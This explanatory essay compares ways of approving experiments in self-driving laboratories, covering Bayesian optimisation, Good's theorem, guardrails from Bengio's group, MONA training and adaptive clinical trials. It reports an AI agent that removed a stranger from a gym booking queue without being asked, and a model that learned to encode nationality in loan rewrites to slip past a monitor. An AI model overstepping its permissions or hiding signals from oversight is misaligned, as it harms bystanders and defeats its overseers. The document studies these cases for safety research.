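# Approving an adaptive experimental policy or approving each experiment

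## What the reviewer signs: an experiment, a policy or a set of limits

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, machines carry them out, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists use these laboratories to search more combinations of ingredients and conditions than anyone could test one by one. Someone still has to approve the work, because an experiment can waste scarce material, break equipment or injure people. In an ordinary laboratory, the reviewer can often read a list of planned experiments, but in a self-driving laboratory no complete list exists at the start because later experiments depend on earlier results. The reviewer can approve each experiment as it comes up, give a single approval to the rule that will choose the experiments, or approve a set of limits and let any experiment within them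 run.

### The loop

Laboratory robots are much older than self-driving laboratories. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses the term "self-driving laboratory" only for systems that both select experiments and interpret results in a closed feedback loop, so a robot that works through a fixed set of samples overnight does not qualify. King traces the design to Eve, a robot for early drug discovery, and describes a repeating cycle of prediction, selection, execution, measurement and learning.

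*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes about the simplest such laboratory that still uses commercial equipment. A robot mixes red, yellow and blue food colouring with water to match a target pattern of light absorption. A program proposes four volumes that add up to 250 microlitres. The robot dispenses and mixes them, a plate reader measures the absorbance at three wavelengths, and the program adds the result to its record and proposes another mixture. In each round, the physical work took about four and a half minutes, and choosing the mixture took less than 20 seconds on average. A campaign of 48 rounds ran for about four hours without human intervention.

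### A ten-run campaign

Unlike food colouring, a reactor may be dangerous. Suppose a chemist has a small cooled reactor and ten runs in which to raise a reaction's yield, the share of the starting material that becomes the desired product. The chemist can vary the temperature from 40 to 100 °C and the concentration of the starting material from 0.2 to 2.0 moles per litre. Each run, at one temperature and one concentration, is an experiment. The ten runs together, each chosen after the earlier results are in, are a campaign.

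The reaction gives off heat. The British safety regulator HSE explains that thermal runaway begins when a reaction generates heat faster than the surroundings carry it away, and that the rate of heat generation depends on temperature and composition. The pressure from a runaway can burst the vessel. Suppose the mixture overheats above some threshold temperature within the chemist's range, that the threshold is lower for a concentrated mixture than for a dilute one, and that nobody knows what it is.

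A milder form of this problem is common. Snapp and Brown (2023) point out in *Driving school for self-driving labs* that a laboratory can avoid invalid experiments if it knows their boundary in advance. If it does not know the boundary, but its equipment can safely attempt invalid experiments, the campaign can learn the boundary as it runs. In the reactor, learning the boundary by trial means that at least one run crosses it.

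After five runs the record might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Run | Temperature (°C) | Concentration (mol/L) | Yield (%) | Rise above set temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 22 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50 | 1.5 | 31 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 80 | 0.5 | 47 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 65 | 1.0 | 44 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 80 | 1.0 | 58 | 2.1 |

### History, policy and trajectory

The table is the campaign's history through run 5. It lists the experiments done and the results obtained. A policy is a rule that takes the history and returns the next experiment.

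next experiment = policy(history)

Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, write this as ξₜ = π(hₜ₋₁), where ξₜ is the experiment at step t, π is the policy, and hₜ₋₁ is the history of every pair of settings and outcome through the previous step. The history is empty before run 1. What goes into it afterwards is partly a design decision. For example, an optimiser built to raise yield may receive the yield column but never the column on the right.

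A trajectory is the sequence of experiments and results that a policy produces in one campaign. One policy has many possible trajectories. If run 5 had yielded 40 per cent instead of 58, run 6 and those after it might well have tested different conditions. Rainforth and colleagues treat the experiments under an adaptive policy as random variables, because each depends on outcomes that nobody has seen yet. Small chance differences can be enough to make two trajectories diverge. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) lists several sources of such differences in controller tuning, including a random starting state, disturbances, noisy measurement and chance inside the controller itself.

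A fixed list of ten experiments also fits the formula, as a policy that ignores the history. The list shows the reviewer every experiment that will run, so approving it is the same as approving each experiment in advance. Rainforth and colleagues note that an adaptive design is usually more effective, since each choice can draw on earlier results. For the same reason, nobody can list the experiments beforehand.

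### What kind of policy lands on the desk

The most readable policy is a written decision table or a short set of rules. For the reactor, the rules might be to start at 50 °C, raise the temperature by 10 °C each run for as long as the yield keeps rising, then step the temperature back and raise the concentration. Working laboratories use policies not much longer than that. *AI-driven robotic chemist for autonomous synthesis of organic molecules* describes a robot, Synbot, whose decision module continues the current recipe, withdraws it in favour of another, or stops every recipe on that synthetic route. The robots in *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* apply pass-or-fail tests to two kinds of measurement. When one product passed the first test and failed the second, a reader could see which rule produced each result. But even readable rules can take an experiment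 far from its starting conditions. If the yield keeps rising, the reactor reaches 100 °C on run 6. The chemist can't avoid this by writing a separate line for every possible history, because ten runs would need 29,524 lines even with yields sorted into only three classes.

The method a reviewer is most likely to meet is Bayesian optimisation, which *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) calls the most widely used algorithm for finding the next experiment in self-driving labs. It suits slow or expensive experiments, which are common. In *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) say that a typical materials problem has 5 to 15 variables and that each experiment takes days to weeks.

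The method combines a surrogate model with an acquisition function. The surrogate model is a statistical stand-in for the real reaction. It uses the results so far to predict the yield at any combination of temperature and concentration, and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The uncertainty is small near completed runs and grows with distance from them. The acquisition function combines each candidate's prediction and uncertainty into a single score, and the laboratory runs the candidate with the highest score next. It then refits the model with the new result and scores the candidates again. The model needs a few results before its predictions are useful, so Qin and colleagues started each of their Bayesian campaigns with 12 random mixtures and used the optimiser to choose the other 36.

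The score has to balance exploitation (going where the model predicts a high yield) against exploration (going where the model is unsure). Snapp and Brown illustrate this with a function known as the upper confidence bound, which in simplified form is

score = predicted yield + λ × uncertainty

where λ is a weight that a person chooses. Say that after run 5 the model predicts a yield of 60 per cent at 80 °C and 1.1 mol/L, with an uncertainty of 2 points, and 57 per cent at 95 °C and 1.5 mol/L, with an uncertainty of 8. With λ at 0 the milder experiment wins, 60 to 57. With λ at 1 the hotter one wins, 65 to 62, and the switch comes at 0.5. So a number that somebody typed in before the campaign decides whether run 6 is a small step or a jump to a temperature no run has tried.

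λ is part of one of six settings that Snapp and Brown say a person must choose. The six are the range of the variables, the measure of performance, the surrogate model, the acquisition function, the way of searching for its maximum, and the past results that feed the model. A reviewer can read all of these in a few minutes. The next experiment does not follow from them by inspection, however; someone has to run the calculation on an actual history. *Explainable Bayesian Optimization* (2024) treats the method's recommendations as coming out of a black box and extracts rules to explain them to engineers. Good logs help too. The software of Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, stores each suggestion together with its score, the model's prediction and the uncertainty, so a reader can work out why an experiment came up, once it has come up.

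A trained network is harder to read. In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) trained one on 1,349 past CRISPR screens, which alter genes to find those that affect some trait of a cell ("hits"). The network takes a description of the new screen and the results so far and ranks the remaining genes, and the top 100 become the next batch. The ranking comes from a large set of learned numbers, none of which is a rule that a reviewer could accept or strike out. But people can feed the network different histories and compare the outputs. When Edwards and colleagues withheld the results of the first 300 genes in one screen, the next batch contained 7 hits instead of 11. They also removed single results to see which genes moved up or down the ranking, and warned that such links describe the model's decisions and are not established biology. A reviewer could test the reactor's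 policy in the same way, by giving it invented histories one at a time.

The last kind, a language-model agent, is a program in which a large language model reads the history and proposes the next experiment, often with tools for calculation. Qin and colleagues ran one, built on the model Claude Opus 5, on the same robot as their Bayesian optimiser. Before the first mixture, a reviewer could have read a prompt, the name of a model and the description of two tools. The prompt did not specify what the agent went on to do with those tools. The agent fitted straight lines and several families of curves, changed methods as data came in, checked whether the instrument was drifting, and never used the Bayesian optimisation library available to it.

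The researchers saved the agent's written reasons for each mixture, which makes this in one sense the most readable policy, but those reasons may not reveal what drives the choices. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, gave agents scrambled results from gene experiments and found that they did as well as with the true ones. On one dataset, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 57.6 hits with scrambled results and 59.4 with real ones. Such an agent could write a sensible paragraph about the latest data and choose the same genes without it. The finding probably does not apply as strongly to current models. The agent of Qin and colleagues saw only variables called x and y, so it could not fall back on knowledge of colour, yet it matched all three targets within 23 rounds. That would be hard to do while ignoring the results. But the colour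 experiment did not test whether the agent could accurately describe how it used them.

Some laboratories combine the two approaches. In Möller and colleagues' system, an agent writes a program that runs Bayesian optimisation, and the agent steps in again when the campaign needs interpretation or revision. A five-day flow-chemistry campaign run this way raised a yield from 30 to 59 per cent over 23 experiments. The reviewer of such a campaign can read the program, but the agent may later revise it. In *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that any such system should record the information it used, the tools it called, the constraints it checked and the experiment it finally ran.

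### Three signatures

Chen and colleagues also add a feasible set to the formula. At each point, the policy chooses from this set, which contains the experiments that chemistry, equipment, safety and budget allow. Under experiment approval, the reviewer signs the policy's output, which is the chosen experiment. Under policy approval, the reviewer signs the rule for choosing experiments, and under limits approval, the feasible set.

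Under experiment approval, the reviewer at run 6 sees the table of five results and a proposal to use 95 °C and 1.5 mol/L. The proposal may include the optimiser's forecast of a 57 ± 8 per cent yield. The reviewer can see that run 5 rose 2.1 °C above its set temperature, more than twice as far as any earlier run. The reviewer's signature approves only run 6. If the reviewer refuses, the policy has to propose something different, and either way run 7 requires another decision. The reviewer need not know anything about the policy, and would check a colleague's suggestion in the same way.

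Under policy approval, the reviewer decides before run 1, when there are no results yet. For Bayesian optimisation, the reviewer receives the six settings and the code; for a network, the trained file and an account of its training; for an agent, the prompt, the model and its tools. The reviewer signs once, and whatever experiments the policy chooses are then run, including one at 95 °C and 1.5 mol/L if earlier results lead there. The approval can include a re-approval trigger, a condition stated in advance that stops the campaign until the reviewer has looked again, such as "Stop if the mixture rises more than 5 °C above the set temperature".

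Changing λ from 1 to 0.2 after run 4 would be an amendment, which is a change to something already approved and needs its own approval. Amendments could be frequent. Snapp and Brown recommend revisiting the settings throughout a campaign, as they did in their own campaign of more than 25,000 experiments over two years.

A reviewer who approves a set of limits also signs before run 1, but the approval documents specify which experiments are permitted without specifying how they will be chosen. For the reactor, they might allow the named reagents, temperatures from 40 to 85 °C, concentrations up to 1.2 mol/L and ten runs. Any experiment within those limits may run without further sign-off, and the laboratory's software blocks a run at 95 °C regardless of who or what proposed it. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) describe using this form of approval in Toronto in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design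 Gap*. A researcher approved a measurement campaign's objective, method, budget and permitted samples once, and an agent then chose the measurements.

In practice, policy approval and limits approval overlap, because a Bayesian optimiser's settings already include ranges for its variables. They differ when the laboratory wants to change something. A chemist with approved limits can replace the optimiser with a language-model agent after run 4 without telling anyone, whereas under an approved policy that replacement is an amendment.

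The definitions don't settle which of the three approvals is most useful. That depends on whether a careful reviewer could have foreseen, before run 1, that this campaign would move towards 95 °C and a concentrated mixture. It also depends on which dangers are visible in a single proposal, and which appear only in the sequence of proposals or in a corner of the permitted range where each setting looks harmless by itself. A trigger set at 5 °C may stop the reactor in time, or may only record that the mixture has already begun to run away. The number of proposals one person can read carefully also matters, since a campaign may have ten runs or 25,000. Finally, whatever chooses the experiments may have changed by run 6, so that it is no longer what the reviewer approved.

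## The case for approving each experiment

At run 6 of the reactor campaign, a reviewer who approves experiments one at a time knows that the mixture in run 5 rose 2.1 °C above its set temperature. A reviewer who approved the policy before run 1 had to decide without that figure. The case for approving each experiment starts with the reviewer's ability to consider more results while still being able to refuse the next run. Decision theorists have worked out how to calculate the value of those extra results and when they have no value.

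### The value of waiting for a result

The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of an ideal decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of this result in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Suppose a laboratory plans two experiments. The first is safe, and its result bears on whether the second is safe too. After a benign result, which has a probability of 0.9, the second experiment is worth +10. After a warning, which has a probability of 0.1, it is worth −200, because it would probably wreck the reactor. Skipping it is worth 0. With two possible results and two choices, there are four ways to proceed:

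| Second experiment | After a benign result (0.9) | After a warning (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it regardless | +10 | −200 | −11 |
| Never run it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run it only if benign | +10 | 0 | 9 |
| Run it only after a warning | 0 | −200 | −20 |

A reviewer who must answer yes or no before the first result can choose only between the top two rows. Unconditional approval has an expected value of (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 200) = −11, so the reviewer should say no. The laboratory then gets 0 and gives up an experiment that had a 90% chance of going well. A reviewer who waits for the first result can say yes if it is benign and no if it is a warning, which raises the expected value to 9.

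The general proof makes the same comparison. Someone who decides early picks one act to cover every result. Someone who decides late picks the best act for each result, and is free to pick the same act every time, so waiting can't do worse on average. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reduces this to one line:

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

Here g(k, j) is the probability of result k multiplied by the expected value of act j given that result. The left side is the expected value if the reviewer chooses an act after seeing the result, and the right side is the expected value if the reviewer chooses before seeing it. In the example, the left side is 9 + 0 and the right side is the larger of −11 and 0. The two sides are equal when the same act is best whatever the result, so the reviewer gains nothing by seeing a result that could not change the decision.

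Skyrms also states the proof's assumptions. Looking must cost nothing, and it must not disturb the thing being examined. He illustrates disturbance with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. The same choices must also remain open after looking. This condition can fail in a reactor, because a warm mixture keeps reacting while a proposal waits for review. Finally, the reviewer must be certain in advance that they will revise their probabilities correctly and then choose the best act.

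Noisy instruments are less of a problem than vague opinions. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the theorem to uncertain evidence. But Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs, such as a chemist who will say only that the chance of a runaway is between 1 and 20 per cent.

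Evidence may also lead to worse decisions when the observer can't tell exactly what it rules out. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with one hand and 60 unmarked positions. A quick glance rules out everything except the true position and its two neighbours, but the observer can't tell exactly which three positions are left. Someone then offers bets on whether the position is odd or even. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. The two neighbours are always odd when the true position is even, and even when it is odd, so the glance makes the wrong answer seem two-thirds likely. An observer who bets after glancing therefore loses every time. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether evidence ever works like this. A logged temperature avoids the problem because the reviewer can see the reading, but a judgement by eye of how fast a mixture is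 bubbling might not.

### Results that nobody provided for

The third row of the table can also describe a policy. A laboratory could approve the rule "proceed only if benign" before the first experiment, let software apply it, and get the same 9. Ahmed and Salow think the sounder lesson to draw from Good is that it helps to make the act depend on the answer to a question. Looking before deciding is one way to do that. In their example, a computer places a bet according to what a coin is made of, which the bettor may never find out. This principle still holds in the clock example, where Good's theorem fails.

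An ideal reviewer, who could think through every possible result in advance, would gain nothing by approving each experiment instead of a well-written policy. The two approaches differ only when a result occurs that the policy's author didn't plan for.

In a laboratory, a result that the policy's author did not foresee can make a large difference. Suppose the first experiment has a third possible result, with a probability of 0.03, in which the temperature stays normal but a solid forms on the cooling coil. The coil then cools poorly, and the second experiment is again worth −200. The chance of a benign result falls to 0.87. If the policy's author considered only temperature, the software treats the third result as benign and runs the second experiment. The policy is now worth (0.87 × 10) − (0.03 × 200) = 2.7. Approving each experiment is worth 8.7 if the reviewer sees the solid and refuses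 the second experiment.

The policy could have included the rule "stop if anything unusual happens", and it would then have matched the reviewer as long as the software could recognise the solid as unusual. The software can't do that if the history contains only yields and temperatures, but neither can a reviewer who sees only the same table. A reviewer has an advantage only if they look at the reactor, or at least at a photograph of it.

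Experiment approval also requires less foresight. A reviewer has to judge only the ten histories that actually occur, while the author of a complete decision table for the reactor has to get all 29,524 lines right. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) considers decision trees whose growth nobody can model in full detail beforehand. It proposes cutting the tree off where foresight ends and attaching a personal estimate of value to each cut branch. A policy's author could do the same for the reactor, with a rough figure for "whatever happens above 90 °C". A reviewer at run 6 can replace part of that estimate with the results of the first five runs.

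Someone who approves only a goal can miss a harmful step toward it. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount ABC News reports about an Australian who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue. The user immediately asked it to undo the change, but it could not. He hadn't told it to remove anyone, and would presumably have said no if it had shown him that step first. A drug trial in Rennes in 2016 also supports approving each step, because staff there gave volunteers another dose the morning after one of them had gone into hospital.

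### How Scientist AI would choose experiments

Someone who reviews experiments one at a time still depends on whatever proposes them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) want the proposals to come from a system with no goals of its own. Their design, Scientist AI, has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data and gives each one a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighting each prediction by its theory's probability.

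To choose experiments, the system would first learn to estimate how informative a candidate is. It takes a candidate experiment, samples a theory that bears on it, and then samples an outcome on the assumption that the theory is true. Each simulated outcome gets a score, the logarithm of a ratio:

log [ P(outcome | theory, experiment) / P(outcome | experiment) ]

The average score is the experiment's information gain, which measures how much the outcome is likely to narrow down the theories. A neural network learns from many simulated cases to estimate this average. A second network then proposes experiments, and is more likely to propose those with higher information gain.

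Suppose two theories of the reactor are equally probable, and only one predicts that a mixture at 95 °C and 1.5 mol/L will run away. Running that experiment would show which theory is right, for a gain of one bit, the most any experiment can give when there are two equally likely theories. It would also have a 50 per cent chance of causing a runaway. A run at 50 °C would gain nothing, because both theories predict the same small rise in temperature. A run at 82 °C might be nearly as informative at far less risk, if one theory predicts a rise of 4 °C and the other 2 °C, but information gain alone gives no reason to prefer it.

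For this reason Bengio and colleagues add a guardrail that checks each proposed experiment before it is run. The guardrail uses the same system to estimate the probability that the experiment violates at least one plausible reading of a safety rule, and rejects the experiment if that probability exceeds a threshold. The estimate averages over theories, so if a safe theory and a dangerous one are equally probable, the estimated probability of harm is near one half, whereas a system that had settled on the safe theory would put it near zero.

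Bengio and colleagues write that "Humans can then perform or simulate the sampled experiments", and that the new data go back into the cycle. They do not say that a person must approve each experiment, who that person would be, or what they should see before deciding. The guardrail may defer to humans in ambiguous or high-risk cases. Bengio and colleagues also mention a narrow AI agent operating a drug-discovery robot, and suggest Scientist AI as an additional safety layer for such agents, again without requiring a person to approve each action.

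A chemist who performs a proposed experiment by hand can decline to do it, so their research cycle contains a veto even though they never describe one. In a self-driving laboratory, a robot performs the experiment, so the veto disappears unless somebody deliberately restores it.

Lu and Bengio are more explicit about when people are involved. Before an important action, a predictor estimates its likely benefits and harms and how uncertain they are. Criteria fixed in advance then determine whether the action goes ahead, needs more checks or a person's approval, or is blocked. This guardrail can use every result so far, which is also the main advantage of approving each experiment. But people see only the cases that the criteria send to them, so they may never see a danger that the predictor underestimates.

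### Whether a closed loop is an agent

Another argument for a human decision at each step concerns what kind of system the laboratory becomes without one. Bengio and colleagues describe agency as a combination of the ability to act on the world, a preference for some outcomes over others, and intelligence, each a matter of degree. They also hold that pursuing a goal requires some lasting memory of it. Scientist AI is meant to lack such a memory, so each query starts afresh and identical queries get identical answers.

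An automatic loop can make a system built around a predictor behave like an agent, even if no single component is one. Bengio and colleagues say that someone could deliberately turn Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and the new observations back into the next query. They warn that a user might also do this by accident, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and having other software carry out the answers. A self-driving laboratory does something very similar, with the experimental history serving as memory, the robot acting, and the campaign's objective providing the goal.

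This description seems right, but it is broad enough to include the food-colouring robot, which has a Bayesian optimiser, a memory, a goal and a pair of pipettes, and which nobody needs to worry about. The risk depends on how capable the predictor is and how much the robot can do. A powerful predictor connected to a laboratory that can order its own reagents is more worrying.

Putting a person in the loop limits what the system can do, because each output becomes a request. It is less clear that this prevents agency, since the history still grows and the objective stays the same. If the reviewer approves everything, the trajectory is the same as the automatic loop's, only slower. Bengio and colleagues note that a system which only answers questions can still affect the world through the people who act on its answers. Human review breaks the loop to the extent that the reviewer sometimes decides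 differently from the system, for independent reasons.

Later work from LawZero, where Bengio now does this research, places less weight on having a person at every step. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The guarantee covers only the predictor, and they leave the safety of agents built around it to future work. Any agency the system needs goes into a scaffold, the surrounding code that calls the predictor and determines how its answers are used. Every choice in the scaffold must follow explicit criteria that people have audited. Someone therefore reads the rules before the system runs, which is closer to approving a policy than to approving each experiment.

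Their guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system releases an output with the odds if it withholds the output. Applied to the reactor, a run that raised the chance of a runaway from 0.1 to 2 per cent would raise the natural logarithm of the odds by about 3, and a threshold of 3 would block it. The comparison assumes that withholding is the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that the system needs a safe fallback action where doing nothing carries its own risk. A human reviewer needs one too. Refusing run 6 is safe while the reactor is empty, but if the proposal is to add coolant to a mixture that is already heating up, waiting for an absent reviewer is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues also note that outputs which each pass the check can add up to a larger risk. A human approving one experiment at a time faces the same problem.

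### Training a system on approved steps

A reviewer can block a step, but this does not change what the policy has learned to aim for. If the policy has learned to get results by spreading something objectionable over several steps, each step may look fine to the reviewer. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed at Google DeepMind, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, that addresses this problem during training.

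In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise reward over a whole sequence of steps. An early step can therefore pay off by setting up a later one, even when the later one is a form of cheating. MONA removes the later rewards from the calculation and replaces them with an overseer's judgement:

ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards from later steps

MONA: reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

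The overseer considers future consequences, so the system can still learn to take actions that are useful later, as long as the overseer can see why they would be useful.

One of the experiments used invented loan applications. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality indicated it every time, which created a strong incentive to cheat.

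With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewrite. It scored higher than it could have without using nationality, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It described the balance of income and expenses favourably for a Welsh applicant, whom the data labelled as one to accept, but called the same margin worryingly thin for an English applicant with identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change had no effect on it.

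The experiment counts both for and against step-by-step approval. The monitor in effect reviewed single steps, reading every rewrite and passing nearly all of them, including those that carried the hidden signal. Checking each step failed against a system trained on whole sequences, but the same monitor was enough when training gave the system no reason to coordinate its steps. A laboratory that relies on approving each experiment therefore has a reason to look beyond the experiments and ask how the policy was trained.

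MONA also requires the overseer to judge a step without using its outcome. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after the step, by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring its decision, the cheating came back. This requirement is compatible with Good's preference for deciding with results in hand, because a reviewer at run 6 can still use the results of runs 1 to 5. Under MONA, the reviewer should judge run 6 before seeing its result, and the laboratory should not later train the policy on which approvals ended in high yields.

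Farquhar and colleagues say that a system trained with MONA will, almost by definition, earn less reward than one trained the ordinary way. Their example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only afterwards that it was brilliant. No overseer would have approved the move in advance, so a system trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In 2025 the researchers presented the method as preparation for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for the systems that existed then.

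### What a review costs

Good's theorem assumes that looking at a result has no downside, but a review always has one. Wheeler argues that every apparent exception to the theorem contains a hidden downside to learning, which should be stated and weighed. In the two-experiment example, let q be the probability of a warning. If q is below about 0.048, approving the second experiment blindly beats refusing it, and seeing the first result before deciding adds 200q to the expected value. That is 2 when q is 0.01 and 0.2 when q is 0.001. If the time and delay of a review are equivalent to a loss of 0.5, the review is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. The argument for experiment approval therefore supports reviewing only those experiments where a bad result is reasonably likely or would cause a very large loss.

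A five-minute review of each round would double the length of Qin and colleagues' 48-round food-colouring campaign. For Snapp and Brown's 25,000 experiments, one minute each comes to more than 400 hours. One person could do that much reviewing over two years, but not at night as each run finishes, and probably not as attentively on the last day as on the first.

Lapses of attention undermine Good's other assumption, that the reviewer chooses well. In the example with the fouled cooling coil, the temperature rule was worth 2.7 and a perfect reviewer 8.7. A reviewer who misses one dangerous result in ten, whether a warning or a fouled coil, is worth 6.1. One who misses a quarter of them is worth 2.2, slightly less than the temperature rule, which doesn't account for the coil. The reviewer and the rule are worth the same when the reviewer misses about 23 per cent. If the software stops whenever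 there is a warning and the reviewer who misses a quarter checks the remaining results, the combination is worth 7.2. On these invented figures, even a mediocre reviewer is worth having as long as there is another safeguard.

### Steps whose purpose is hard to see

A reviewer may also refuse a good experiment because its purpose isn't obvious. The optimiser proposed the hotter experiment for run 6, despite its lower predicted yield, because that prediction is so uncertain. A reviewer could reasonably reject it because of the heat, but rejecting it for the lower yield would be a mistake, since the experiment is meant to reduce that uncertainty. A reviewer who rejected every exploratory run for its lower predicted yield would in effect set λ, the weight on uncertainty, to zero, and the campaign would settle on the first good conditions it found.

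The obvious remedy is to attach a reason to each proposal. Farquhar and colleagues allow for this but warn that it can make cheating within a single step more likely, since the system may learn to write reasons that win approval. A Bayesian optimiser's stored prediction and uncertainty are safer in this respect because they come directly from the calculation used to choose the experiment, whereas a language-model agent's written reason may not reflect how it made its choice.

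The reviewer's foresight does not have to be perfect. Farquhar and colleagues ran another experiment in which a simulated agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched, and could cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. When they added random errors to the overseer's approval, the agent trained on single steps did the right thing less consistently. Even with large errors, though, letting the agent plan a few steps ahead could produce good performance without cheating.

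They advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. A chemist can easily judge one reactor run, with a temperature and a concentration. The gene-selection network of Edwards and colleagues proposes 100 genes at a time, and a biologist may approve the batch as a single experiment without knowing why most of the genes are in it.

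## The case for approving the policy

A reviewer can examine every experiment in a campaign, find nothing wrong with any of them, and still approve a campaign that often reports effects that aren't real. How often it reports such effects depends on the policy's rules for choosing experiments and for stopping, so a reviewer who looks only at individual experiments can't determine the rate.

### Five looks at one question

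Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new catalyst gives a different yield from the old one, and the two are in fact identical. It runs them side by side in five equal batches. After each batch, it tests all the results so far at the usual 5 per cent level, and it stops and announces a difference as soon as a result is significant. With identical catalysts, a single test at that level gives a significant result 5 per cent of the time.

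Let X₁ to X₅ be the differences between the catalysts in the five batches, scaled so that chance alone gives each an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After k batches the laboratory calculates

Zₖ = (X₁ + … + Xₖ) / √k

and announces a difference if Zₖ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Each Zₖ has a 5 per cent chance of crossing one of those lines, but the chance that at least one of the five does so is about 14 per cent. If the tests used separate data, it would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. The true figure is lower because each test reuses the earlier batches, so the five results tend to agree.

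The remedy is to set stricter thresholds before the first batch. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold at every look. With five looks, a threshold of about 1.6 per cent brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5 per cent. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed thresholds that start extremely strict and end close to the ordinary 5 per cent.

| Look | Chance of a false announcement by this look, testing at 5% each time | Pocock's threshold | O'Brien and Fleming's threshold |
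|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 1.6% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Suppose the third test comes out at 4 per cent, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 4 per cent of the time. A reviewer who approves each look separately accepts the result because it passes the usual test. But the data do not show whether the laboratory would have stopped after five looks or gone on to 20, which would have raised the chance of a false announcement to 25 per cent. With no limit on the number of looks, that chance approaches certainty. A careful reviewer can count the looks already taken but can't choose the right threshold without knowing how many more there might be, so someone has to set that number, or at least a rule for it, in advance.

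Many Bayesian statisticians would object that the data mean the same thing whatever the laboratory had planned to do next. They would say that a reviewer who starts with sensible probabilities and updates them correctly may look at the data as often as they like, which fits Good's theorem about free information. This seems right for a reviewer who only wants to know what to believe about one catalyst. But a regulator who judges hundreds of products also wants to know how often its procedure will approve a useless one, and that rate depends on the laboratory's plan.

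### Estimates that go wrong together

How a campaign makes its choices and when it stops can also distort the estimated size of an effect. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is a draft guideline on trials that change as results come in, from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree common guidelines. It warns that a trial that can stop early for success tends to exaggerate the benefit, because it is more likely to stop when the data are extreme. Choosing the treatment with the best interim result also tends to exaggerate the benefit.

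A laboratory that searches for a high yield routinely reports its highest measurement. Suppose it tries ten sets of conditions that all have a true yield of 50 per cent, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten measurements will be about 53 per cent on average, so the reported yield will be about 3 points too high even though every measurement is sound.

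ICH raises another problem with trials that steer new participants towards whichever treatment is doing better. If conditions change during the trial, the treatments are no longer tested under the same conditions. Suppose a laboratory makes ten runs a day with two identical catalysts, and a fresh batch of solvent raises every yield from 40 to 50 per cent on the second day. On day one, the policy gives eight runs to the old catalyst and two to the new. The new one does slightly better by chance, so on day two the policy reverses the split. The old catalyst averages (8 × 40 + 2 × 50) / 10 = 42 per cent and the new one 48. No reviewer would have had grounds to refuse any of the 20 runs. A reviewer who read the policy could have asked for an even split each day, or for an analysis that compares the catalysts only within days.

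### How regulators approve an adaptive trial

ICH defines an adaptive design as one that allows changes to a trial based on interim results, with the possible changes written into the protocol before the trial starts. A change that a committee proposes because of an unexpected result falls outside the guideline and counts as an amendment.

Before a trial begins, the company or institution responsible for it (the sponsor) should specify and justify:

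- how many interim analyses there will be, and when
- what kind of change each one may lead to
- how statisticians will calculate the interim results
- the rule that is expected to govern the decision
- how they will analyse the final data
- how the sponsor will protect the trial's integrity, including who may see what

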